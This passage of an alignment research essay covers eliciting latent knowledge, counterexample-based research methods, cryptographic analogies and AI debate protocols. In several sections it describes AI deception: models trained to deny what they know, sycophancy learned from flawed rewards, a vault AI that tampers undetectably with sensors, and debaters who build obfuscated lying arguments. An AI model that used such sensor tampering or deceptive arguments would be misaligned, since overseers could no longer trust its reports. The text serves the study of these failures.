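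### Secrets and flattery in 2025 and 2026

More recent work often starts with a model trained to conceal something. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. The researchers recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations, and described the setting as a proof of concept.

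In a second paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and others trained three families of models to use knowledge that they denied having. One model wrote replies suited to a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. In every setting, the most effective techniques relied on writing the opening words of a reply and letting the model continue, which led it to reveal the secret. These techniques required no access to the model's internal workings.

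In these experiments, models deliberately conceal facts that humans can easily understand. The results show that training a model to deny something doesn't necessarily make the information hard to recover. A human simulator poses a different problem because it may not have learned to conceal anything, which would leave no concealment to interrupt.

Other researchers have built more elaborate reporters. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a move from simple probes to separate models trained to interpret activations, and proposes training an additional persona inside the model. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states, but its trainers still have to find out whether it answers honestly on questions they can't check. *MechELK* (2026), which combines several interpretability techniques, claims to find latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where a model's answer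 is wrong or evasive. Interpreting that figure also requires knowing how often the method attributes knowledge to a model that doesn't have it.

The experiments in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* come closer to Turner's question, because they vary how a model learns from flawed feedback. In one of them, a small language model had to say whether a user's one-digit sum was right. The reward depended on a number *s*, which stood for how much the evaluator liked agreement:

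| User's sum | Model's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct" | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | *s* |
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 1 |

During training, *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. When it was above 1, the model earned more by endorsing a wrong sum than by correcting it. If *s* was spread evenly over that range, endorsing and correcting a wrong sum both earned an average of 1, so the reward didn't favor the correct verdict for a model without access to *s*. This is nearly the tie that ARC's breaker looks for.

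With no description of the evaluator, the trained model falsely agreed 47.9% of the time, almost the same as before training (47.4%). When each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and the final test described a strict evaluator, the rate fell to an average of 21.6% across nine runs that differed only in their random seed. The model learned to follow the description in six of these runs and remained about as sycophantic as before in the other three.

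A second experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles and then tested it for even-handedness. The model scored 82.0% before this training. Afterward, it scored 49.8% if the articles were unlabeled and 64.8% if each came with a description of its slant, so the labels prevented a little less than half of the drop.

Both experiments were small, and another AI model graded the political one. Still, they show that the same flawed feedback can produce quite different behaviour depending on the prompts and the random seed. This supports Turner's view that the training settings deserve study, as well as the breaker's more modest claim that nobody should assume the better outcome.

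### From current models to later ones

All these experiments share a limitation that Mallen and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers need to know the answers to score a method, so they use questions that are hard for a restricted supervisor instead of questions that no expert can answer. The experiments can therefore test whether a reporter generalizes from easy questions to hard ones, but not what happens when a model relies on concepts that no human has, as in most of ARC's later counterexamples.

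Researchers disagree about whether the truth becomes easier to recover from models as they become more capable. Mallen and colleagues found that probes recovered more of it from more capable models. Farquhar and colleagues expect stronger models to be better at representing other people's beliefs, which would make an unsupervised method more likely to pick out an opinion instead of the model's knowledge. Both could be right, because a stronger model might represent the truth more clearly and also contain more representations that could be mistaken for it.

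*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that an Anthropic researcher adapted from an internal document in late 2025, argues that the models of the time had not yet tested the hard part of oversight. People could still understand what those models were doing by reading the transcripts, though they sometimes needed help with long ones. The misaligned behaviour seen so far was also easy to detect, partly because the models wrote out their bad reasoning. On this view, success with such models is weak evidence about systems whose work people can't check. More recent models may already be harder to oversee.

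But the same essay shows that observation can change such judgments. At the start of 2024, its author gave a 5–10% chance that pretraining alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model. After two more years of larger models, the author lowered the estimate to 1–5%. This gives some support to the starting point of Turner's example, in which an agent comes out of pretraining without dangerous goals of its own. It is weaker evidence about what happens after pretraining, since the author was most worried about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, and there had been little of that to observe.

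Christiano is more optimistic about experiments than Demski. In a discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture in December 2022, he argued that researchers could almost certainly study reward manipulation in the laboratory before it became dangerous. He recommended methods that had no particular reason to start failing at the point when AI systems became capable of causing a catastrophe. Alfour doubted that laboratory results would carry over to deployed systems. For example, a deployed AI might store knowledge in notes on the internet, where tools that examine its weights wouldn't find it.

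Christiano's recommendation is hard to apply to a human simulator, because the simulator's answers become wrong just when people can no longer tell. He acknowledged a similar danger in training on human ratings, where the failure might appear only once the AI had surpassed human ability. Running more tests on questions people can check can't remove that danger by itself. An experiment like Turner's, which examines the concepts behind an agent's decisions, might reveal the failure earlier. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes a related case for interpretability, arguing that a more capable model can get better at acting aligned in tests but won't necessarily get better at not thinking about its acting.

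## What a counterexample proves and what a failed search for one suggests

Turner thought researchers gave too much weight to single counterexamples. How much weight one deserves depends on the claim it is meant to refute. Christiano hopes to reach the point where nobody can find a counterexample, which raises the similar question of how much weight a failed search deserves.

### "Always" and "usually"

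Let *x* be a strategy and *W*, as before, the set of test cases consistent with what is known. The claim that the strategy always works is

∀*w* ∈ *W*: *x* is safe in *w*.

One test case in which a strategy fails disproves the claim that it always works. The claim that it usually works is about probability, for example that the strategy is safe with a probability of at least 95%. A failing test case refutes that claim only if it and others like it have a combined probability above 5%. Someone can therefore accept every step of a breaker's story and still expect the strategy to work.

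Many of ARC's counterexamples prove something weaker than "*x* fails in *w*", because the breaker doesn't have to show that training would find the bad reporter. Logicians show that an argument is invalid in a similar way, by describing a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The conclusion may still be true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. ARC's first counterexample refutes the step from "this reporter answers every training question correctly" to "this reporter is honest", so it is compatible with the success that Mallen and colleagues later had with probes trained on easy questions.

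A refutation also depends on the conditions the builder has accepted. One reader of ARC's announcement asked whether ELK would already be solved if the solution didn't have to be competitive, since the counterexample to extending human science relies on that requirement. The reply was a guess that helping humans improve their understanding still wouldn't work without a lot more effort, but that the counterexamples would get weirder. The existing counterexample is therefore an argument against the strategy only when the solution has to be competitive.

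### One story against a whole family

If a counterexample uses only features that every strategy in a family shares, it refutes all of them. For example, any strategy that judges a reporter only by its answers to questions that humans can answer correctly could produce a human simulator. This counterexample doesn't depend on how many questions there are or how the researchers word them, so changing only these doesn't help the builder. ARC's later builders had to change something it did depend on, for example by penalizing the reporter's computation as well as its wrong answers.

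A commenter on *My research methodology* tried to refute an even larger family: every competitive scheme that trains helper models along the way. The commenter's story assumes that no available model is both capable enough to be a useful helper and simple enough to trust without help from another. Researchers therefore end up training an egregiously misaligned helper before they have any other helper that could reduce the danger. The commenter compared this to the path from the first mammal to humans, on which the early animals were too limited to be useful and the later ones might be too capable to be safe. The story depends almost entirely on its opening assumption, so a builder could defeat it by describing one model that is both useful and simple enough to trust.

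People can easily misjudge which strategies a counterexample covers. Another reader of ARC's announcement proposed training the predictor to use human concepts, so that people could understand it. The objection was that the most efficient predictor might use concepts no human has, and anyone who ruled these out would fall behind competitors who didn't. This raised the question of why the objection didn't also defeat ARC's later strategies, which also seemed to push training away from something fast and simple towards something slow and complex.

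The answer was that those strategies change only the reporter. If training the reporter costs 10% as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost raises this to 20%, which a competitive project could probably afford. Restricting the predictor's concepts could cost far more. The objection therefore applies to strategies that interfere with the predictor, but not to every strategy that raises the cost.

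Christiano was similarly careful with his story about an AI that simulates atoms. He described imitative generalization as a family of algorithms that differ in how they represent and search among models that humans can understand. He claimed only that the most obvious versions fail in this story.

### A proposal too vague to refute

The reader who wanted the predictor to use human concepts suggested rewarding it more when people doing "digital neuroscience" on it had an easier time and found more interesting things. An AI with recognizable neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would then score higher than one whose neurons matched no familiar concept.

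Christiano replied that a model rewarded for looking interesting would grow neurons designed to look interesting. The reader presumably wanted those neurons to play a part in the model's real computation, but nobody had a good definition of that. He allowed that the proposal might work if the neuroscientists were skilled enough or had good enough definitions, but then its success would depend mostly on progress in interpretability that hadn't happened yet. He wrote that if the proposal relied on the neuroscientists to think of something clever, the counterexample would be something like "they don't think of anything clever."

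That reply is hardly a counterexample, because it describes no mechanism and would apply to any plan that depends on future insight. The breaker can't do better until the builder says what the neuroscientists would do. Christiano expected any concrete definition of interpretability available at the time to be easy to defeat, even one that relied on human judgment. A vague proposal can therefore go longer without a counterexample than a precise one without being any better. Vagueness is partly why ARC, at the end of its 2021 report, had no clear counterexample to the approach it liked best.

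### A counterexample to the goal

Sometimes a strategy could do everything its builder asked and the outcome would still be bad. *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work involving Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, supposes that someone has solved ELK and obtained the direct translator, then looks for cases in which the owner still doesn't learn where the diamond is.

In the first case, the vault's AI permanently and undetectably tampers with all the sensors so that they show what they would have shown if it had done nothing. The write-up calls this "going into the matrix." The predictor only has to forecast the sensors, so it no longer needs to track the physical diamond. To save computation, it reuses its diamond variable for the fake diamond on the screen, which behaves as the real one would have if left alone. When the owner asks whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct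 translator looks up that variable and answers yes, even if a robber has taken the diamond.

The reporter has translated the predictor's state faithfully, but the predictor no longer keeps the information the owner wants. This refutes the assumption that an owner with a perfect reporter could always find out about the diamond by asking, but it is not a counterexample to a training strategy for ELK.

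The owner could instead ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor must know that, since otherwise it couldn't safely stop tracking the real diamond. In the second case, which is meant to defeat this question as well, the plan creates a "child AI" smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't tell what the child will do, only that the cameras will keep showing a diamond, much as someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves but can predict losing. Once it has predicted what the cameras will show, the predictor may never consider whether the sensors will be compromised. The owner would need to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with them, and there may be further cases in which that question fails too.

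The write-up does not claim that the problem is impossible, because in each case some question would expose the plan. It also does not claim that such predictors are likely, only that they are efficient, accurate and hard to exclude from a worst-case analysis.

The discussion in the comments narrowed the result further. One commenter pointed out that an AI can't carry out a deception using facts it doesn't know. The author answered that the component that chooses the plan could know them even if the predictor didn't. The commenter had imagined a single network in which the predictor, planner and reporter share most of their computation, so the reporter could draw on whatever the planner knew. The author agreed that the examples wouldn't really apply to that design, and concluded that the post was basically a hardness result for ELK without access to the planner. ARC's report hadn't listed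 that access as a requirement, so the counterexample uncovered a missing condition.

### Proving that no solution exists

Nine defeated strategies don't show that ELK is impossible. They establish that for each of nine proposals there is a test case in which the proposal may fail. An impossibility result would have to cover proposals nobody has thought of:

∀*x* ∃*w* ∈ *W*: *x* fails in *w*.

Even a test case that defeated every known strategy would not prove that every strategy must fail, because a new one might handle it. Someone has to prove that separately for a given kind of strategy. Friedl and colleagues did so for training in which evaluators make learnable mistakes, but a strategy outside their assumptions could still succeed. Proofs that a method works, including those for formal models of debate between AI systems, also hold only under their assumptions.

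A commenter on *My research methodology* was reminded of how the computer scientist Nancy Lynch described working on impossibility proofs with her colleagues. They alternate between trying to prove a task impossible and trying to find an algorithm for it, switching whenever they get stuck. She warned against working only on the impossibility proof, because the task might be possible. The builder–breaker game also alternates, but a breaker who wins a round has refuted only one proposal, whereas an impossibility proof would rule out every algorithm for the task.

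A long run of failed proposals is still some evidence that the problem is hard, just as a long run of failed attacks is some evidence that a proposal is sound. Both kinds of evidence get stronger with more and better attempts.

### How much a failed search is worth

Suppose that a proposal has a hidden flaw with probability *p*. If there is a flaw, each attempt to find it succeeds with probability *d*, independently of the others, so the chance that *n* attempts all miss it is (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If there is no flaw, all *n* attempts are certain to find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flaw remains after *n* failed attempts is

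*p*(1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [*p*(1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup> + 1 − *p*].

As an invented example, let *p*, the initial probability that a proposal has a flaw, be 0.9, since most alignment proposals turn out to have flaws, and suppose ten attempts to find one fail. If each attempt had a 20% chance of finding an existing flaw (*d* = 0.2), the probability that one remains falls to about 0.49. If each had only a 5% chance, it falls to about 0.84. Both searches look the same from outside, with ten people trying and finding nothing, but the first is much stronger evidence that the proposal has no flaw. Nobody has measured *d* for alignment proposals, and for a proposal as vague as the one about digital neuroscientists it may be close to zero.

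The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they aren't if the people making them think alike. Suppose a group of researchers can see only half of all possible flaws, and each attempt has a 20% chance of finding a flaw of that kind. If the proposal has a flaw, the first attempt then has a 10% chance of finding it. If the attempts were independent, fifty failures at 10% each would reduce the probability of a flaw to about 0.04. For this group, it stays at about 0.82 however many more times they try, because further attempts can only find flaws that they would almost certainly have found already.

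| Chance of finding an existing flaw | After 10 failures | After 50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% per attempt, independent | 0.49 | 0.0001 |
| 10% per attempt, independent | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 5% per attempt, independent | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| 20% per attempt for half of the flaws, zero for the rest | 0.83 | 0.82 |

In the builder–breaker method, a failed search for a counterexample is limited evidence that a strategy works, because few people have seriously tried the method and one person often plays both sides. Someone who overlooks a possibility while designing a strategy will probably overlook it again while attacking it. When a strategy is repaired, earlier attempts to break it are only partial evidence about the new version.

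Christiano hopes researchers can eventually argue that no failure story exists for a proposal. Once such stories become hard to find, he wrote in the comments, "the game kind of flips around," and researchers can ask why the stories seem impossible, which might lead to that argument. Their confidence would then no longer depend only on how hard they had searched, although they may have overlooked a gap in the argument too. If they can't find an argument, they have to keep working on both sides of the game, and he thought that by then they should give more priority to applied work.

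### Wei Dai's question about cryptography

Cryptographers have decades of experience with this kind of evidence. Christiano had compared his method to early cryptography. In the comments on his post *My research methodology*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, asked why the comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic about alignment, as it had made Dai.

Security proofs in cryptography rest on assumptions. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) recounts that Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that anyone able to decrypt messages in his system could also factor a large number *n*. Cryptographers called the system "provably secure." But the belief that factoring is hard rests on a failed search, since many people have looked for a fast method for ordinary computers and nobody has published one.

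The theorem's proof is correct, but it also doesn't cover an attacker who can get the owner to decrypt messages of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's system encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by *n*, so decrypting means finding a square root. Suppose *n* is 77, which is far too small for real use. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, keeps the remainder 23, and asks the owner to decrypt it. The four square roots of 23 are 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the owner's machine might return 45. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the attacker learns the secret factors, 7 and 11.

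Christiano replied that he wasn't sure why he was less pessimistic than Dai, and that he might change his mind if he went through concrete cases in which people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. But in his experience, theorists could easily describe hypothetical attacks on practical systems, and the systems stayed vulnerable mostly because nobody cared enough to fix them. Dai had linked an article about some systems, and Christiano expected that people had described possible attacks on them before anyone built the systems, at least if the systems had ever had formal scrutiny. He also thought that a layperson with a background in theory, such as himself, could quickly find attacks that a typical security proof didn't exclude.

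He suggested testing this on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, by comparing a published security analysis with a modern implementation. He guessed that people already knew of a material weakness in the analysis. If they didn't, he thought that no one had bothered to look and that an interested layperson could probably find one with moderate effort.

Rabin's system fits Christiano's account quite well, because the attack on *n* = 77 uses the same calculation as the proof. Anyone who understands why decrypting would let you factor *n* can see the danger of decrypting messages for strangers. But Christiano's reply mainly concerns attacks that a proof leaves out. It is less reassuring about a proof's assumptions, which experts may examine for years without finding anything wrong.

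### A key exchange that lasted eleven years

SIKE was a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public channel, designed to withstand quantum computers. It grew out of SIDH, a protocol David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. The protocol uses a huge network of elliptic curves, in which two curves are linked when a certain kind of map, called an isogeny, turns one into the other. Alice and Bob start from the same curve, and each takes a secret walk through the network and publishes the curve where it ends. Each then repeats their own kind of walk from the other's endpoint. They arrive at the same place, which gives them the key. To make the second walk possible, they also have to publish where their secret maps send certain points.

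Breakers had some success with SIDH before 2022. One group found an attack that worked when the protocol's parameters were unbalanced. Another found one that worked against users who reused a key, and SIKE's design allowed for long-term keys. The best known general attack on the standard version needed a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of a prime *p*. In the smallest standard version, *p* has 434 bits, so the attack would take roughly 2<sup>108</sup> steps, far more than any computer could perform.

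On 5 July 2022, the candidate encryption scheme SIKE advanced to the fourth round of a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to choose encryption standards that resist quantum computers. On 30 July, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) showed how to recover SIKE's secret key. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022), Castryck and Decru's first program broke the smallest version in 62 minutes and the most secure one in just under a day. After another expert improved the method, they reported breaking the smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. In a 2023 talk with the same title as their paper, they gave a time of 3 hours and 15 minutes for the most secure version.

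The attack uses the extra points that Alice and Bob publish and a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997. Together they let the attacker test a guess about the next step of a secret walk without knowing the rest. For example, a walk of 100 steps with three choices at each step has 3<sup>100</sup> possible paths, but an attacker who can check each step separately needs at most 300 tests.

According to Quanta Magazine, Decru was trying to extend SIDH's methods to another kind of cryptography. When that didn't work, he wondered whether his approach could attack SIDH instead. Once he and Castryck came across Kani's theorem, the attack took them a day or two. The theorem had been in print for 25 years, and SIDH had been available to attack for 11 of them. Kristin Lauter, who had helped develop SIDH's branch of cryptography and worked on the more complicated surfaces the attack uses, said "shame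 on me" for not thinking of it.

This looks more like the last row of the table than the others. Many attempts failed because people approached the problem in similar ways, then someone who approached it differently succeeded almost immediately. Thomas Prest, a cryptographer, told the magazine that the hard part is "to identify the right new perspective." Lauter's case suggests that even recruiting people with the right knowledge may not be enough.

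The breaking of SIKE counts against Christiano's expectation that theorists can usually describe a system's weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Experts had attacked special cases, but Dustin Moody, who works on the NIST competition, said the full break "came out of the blue." It refuted the central assumption that Alice's and Bob's walks were hard to recover from what they published, whereas the attack on Rabin's system was one that the security analysis had left out. The case supports Dai's worry that a failed search by experts can leave a fatal flaw in place. SIKE's critics also had an advantage that ARC's breakers lack, since they could test an attack by checking whether it produced the key.

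SIKE is also only one case, included here because it was broken. NIST chose four other schemes as winners that month, while Quanta Magazine mentions another candidate, Rainbow, that a researcher broke in a weekend in an earlier round. These cases don't give a failure rate for cryptography, let alone alignment. Jao took some comfort from the timing, since "at least it got broken now," before people came to depend on it. His team has acknowledged on the NIST website that SIKE and SIDH are insecure and that nobody should use them.

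Castryck and Decru listed two features that the attack needs: isogenies of fixed and known degree, and the extra points that Alice and Bob exchange. The attack doesn't apply to other isogeny-based schemes such as CSIDH and SQISign. An alignment breaker who listed the features a counterexample needs would likewise show builders what they could keep.

Christiano gave Dai another reason to doubt the comparison with cryptography. Cryptographers have to assume that an intelligent attacker is looking for the flaw. He thought alignment is more about not creating such an attacker, and he wasn't sure that this problem behaves the same way. If training never produces an AI that searches for ways to deceive people, a flaw in the oversight might go unused. But the main evidence that training doesn't produce such an AI would also be a failed search for counterexamples, so the distinction helps only if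 this is easier to check than the security of a cipher.

Dai also asked what else Christiano would want before anyone let a system become superintelligent. Christiano said he would want a lot of work before using an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic. He listed proofs of the properties that can be proved, and demonstrations of how the system could fail if a key claim were wrong. He would also test the system on inputs designed to make it misbehave, and change its training in ways that seem as bad as possible while still satisfying the assumptions of the safety argument. That last test could catch a failure that everyone working only on paper had missed, because nobody has to imagine it beforehand.

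## Debate between AI systems: counterexamples that led to theorems

Debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do. It is one of the alignment proposals that researchers have proved theorems about. There are several, and researchers developed the later ones to address a counterexample to the original proposal.

### What perfect debaters could settle

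*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game for two agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the agent who said the most useful true thing. Once trained, the agents can answer questions without debating. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

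Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where their judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, so the judge doesn't have to hear them all. If both agents play well, the result is evidence about the whole tree.

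To make this precise, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, the program can answer a question *q* by computing *H*(*q*). If Alice may make a statement *x* and Bob may reply with *y*, the program can settle questions of the form

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

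because Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every reply. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. With polynomially many turns and optimal play, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

One such problem is counting primes. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims 169. She then has to give a count for each half of the range, and says 95 below 500 and 74 above. The true counts are 95 and 73, so Bob points to the upper half. Alice has to divide that half too, and after about ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

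But Bob has to know which half contains the lie. For numbers with hundreds of digits, the best method Irving and colleagues knew for counting primes would take far too long. Their theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. They called the comparison with complexity theory an analogy and said that whether debate works in practice is an empirical question.

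They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if it could change its answer during the game.

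### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions, and changed the rules in response to a series of problems. Dishonest debaters were evasive, so the researchers made each side state explicit claims and objections. Debaters also made ambiguous statements and settled on a convenient meaning later, so the researchers introduced cross-examination. In the version for AI systems, the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, so the copy doesn't know how the debate continued.

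Another problem was that debaters could win by being overconfident. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%, a judge who rewards the debater whose estimate turns out closer will favor the dishonest one 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored the accuracy of the probabilities instead of counting wins.

They had no fix for the obfuscated argument, a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater can find. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two unknown primes. An honest debater can show that it has factors by running a primality test and proving that the test is reliable. A dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but working out which would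 be a step towards factoring the number.

An invented example shows why random checks don't help much. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be correct. The dishonest version has one wrong step and the honest version has none. If a judge who considers the two versions equally likely checks ten random steps and finds no error, the probability that the argument is dishonest falls only from 50% to 49.7%. To bring it below 5%, the judge would have to check 948 steps. Confidence in the individual steps isn't enough either. Someone who is 99.9% sure of each step, with independent doubts, should think it only 37% likely that all of them are right.

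A dishonest debater can construct such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano suggest picking a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right but has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for that subclaim and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024, so the argument almost certainly includes a false premise.

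Barnes and Christiano didn't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that a proof about primality is easier to check than a search for factors. They worried more about physics, where honest arguments were also long and could also fail because of one mistake. Two of these arguments already had about 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side.

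The counterexample refutes the assumption that an honest debater can always find the lie. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can support only conclusions they could verify with that power. In complexity theory terms, polynomial-time debaters can be trusted only on problems in MA, where a randomized polynomial-time program can check a written proof. This falls far short of PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano still expected debate to work for arguments that are small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. The later protocols build on these two exceptions.

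### Writing the argument out in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the earlier assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. A debater has to write out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge. An honest opponent can rerun the argument, find a wrong step and point to it, so the judge has to check only the disputed step.

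Let *n* be the length of the question. If the complete argument has a length polynomial in *n*, the theorem says roughly that

- the honest strategy can always succeed with poly(*n*) steps of computation;
- this remains true if the dishonest strategy uses exponentially many.

This blocks the obfuscated argument because a liar can no longer state a conclusion about a huge range and leave the opponent to search it. To argue that RSA-2048 has no factors, the liar would have to write out far more checks than anyone could. In the 1,000-step example, the opponent can check every step and find the bad one.

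The 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also extend debate to systems that behave randomly. Irving and colleagues had acknowledged in 2018 that their method for debating a simulation worked only if the simulation was deterministic. If it involves chance, two honest runs can have different midpoints, so a disagreement doesn't prove that anyone lied.

Assuming that someone can write down the full argument excludes the counterexample. But a model may reach an answer quickly using concepts that take very long to explain. If it needs a million steps and the human-readable version needs the square of that, the debater has to produce a trillion steps. For software, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare the requirement to documentation so complete that it already answers every plausible criticism of the code. They call this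 a significant sacrifice, because the original game let debaters examine only a small part of the argument.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends the approach to protocols that are also efficient for both sides but use a single prover instead of two debaters. These include protocols for computations that consult human judgement.

### An opponent who only has to estimate

Prover–estimator debate restores the shortcut. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. Her opponent Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, rather than find a flaw. A simplified version goes as follows.

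1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a random answer with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, then divides the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains when she named the direction of the error correctly and loses when she named the opposite one.
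4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 with it. The stakes rise each time.
5. At the lowest level, a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to whether she was right about Bob's error.

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. In the older game, Bob had to choose which subclaim to challenge and lost if he couldn't find the false one. Now Alice has to find an error in Bob's probabilities.

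In the 1,000-step example, suppose Alice says that a flawed argument is sound and divides it into ten parts, each part into ten sections, and each section into ten steps. Bob knows there is one flaw but not where, so he gives the whole argument no chance of being sound and each part a 10% chance of containing the flaw. Whichever part Alice chooses, he gives each of its sections a 1% chance, and then each step 0.1%. These estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from the intermediate rounds. At the end she can bet that Bob has too little confidence in the chosen step. If she can't locate the flaw either, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so her average gain is zero.

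In the appendix to their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number *ρ* to measure how quickly errors grow. An argument is *ρ*-stable if errors of at most *ε* in Bob's probability for each subclaim always lead to an error of at most *ρε* in the probability those subclaims imply for the claim above them. The argument is divided *d* times. The theorem has two parts.

**Completeness.** If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly and has a *ρ*-stable argument, then against any Bob

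expected payoff ≥ 1 / *ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>.

**Soundness.** For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can ensure that, averaged over the questions,

expected payoff < *P*(Alice's answer is right) / *ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *η*.

Here *η* is a small margin that Bob can reduce by doing more work. The second part doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable or its subclaims to be answerable, so it covers obfuscated arguments. An Alice who always lies gets almost nothing, while an honest one with a suitable argument gets a guaranteed minimum.

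Training should therefore favour honesty if Alice commits to a strategy and Bob has time to respond well to it. Suppose Alice can answer the subclaims for all but a fraction *ε* of the questions, and her arguments are stable for all but a fraction *ε*. If both players are close enough to their best strategies, the proof bounds her error rate at 5*ε*. With *ε* at 1%, she would answer fewer than 5% of questions wrongly.

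### The price of a delicate argument

How useful the guarantee is depends on *ρ*. Suppose a claim rests on ten true subclaims and Alice divides the argument three times, as in the 1,000-step example. The values in the table then follow from the definition of stability.

| The claim fails if | *ρ* | Honest Alice's guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Any one subclaim is false | 10 | 1/10,000 |
| At least five are false | 2 | 1/16 |
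| At least eight are false | 1.25 | 0.41 |

The first row describes an ordinary proof, in which every step must be right. Honesty still earns a higher payoff, but the difference is so small that training might not detect it. Bob also has to make *η* smaller than the payoff at stake, and the proof's bound on his work grows as 1/*η*². Moving from the second row to the first therefore multiplies that bound by almost 400,000. The bound also grows exponentially with *q*, so Alice can't divide a claim into many subclaims at once.

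The paper's main text uses a stricter definition, under which errors have to shrink between the evidence and the conclusion. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of an argument in which 90% confidence in each piece of evidence supports 95% confidence in the conclusion. Barnes pointed out in the comments that this excludes any proof that needs all its steps to be correct. The looser definition in the appendix admits such arguments but requires more computation. When one false step is enough to ruin the conclusion, it requires about as much as searching for that step at random.

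One way to make an argument more stable is to support each judgement with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. If nine pieces are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.09% of the time. But the protocol can't check that the errors are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an argument made stable this way also needs independence to be safe, because otherwise the vote may not give the same answer as the original argument.

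*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum post by a student, builds a counterexample from this limitation. Suppose all nine pieces rely on the same source, and that source is wrong 10% of the time. Each piece is still right 90% of the time, so checking them one by one doesn't reveal the problem, but the majority is wrong 10% of the time however many pieces Alice adds. If the correlation between errors is only 0.01, then by the post's measure of variance even billions of pieces are equivalent to no more than 100 independent ones.

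The post doesn't dispute the theorem and notes that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already identified the problem. It suggests that a judge could estimate the correlation from past debates and reject arguments whose remaining risk is too high. A patient adversary might defeat this by behaving well until it had a good record.

### Whether the conditions hold

Barnes and Christiano refuted the 2018 hope for debate by finding a new way for a debater to lie. Because debate has since been formalized, a critic of the 2025 protocol can start from its stated conditions and ask whether trained models meet them. Experiments could answer some of these questions.

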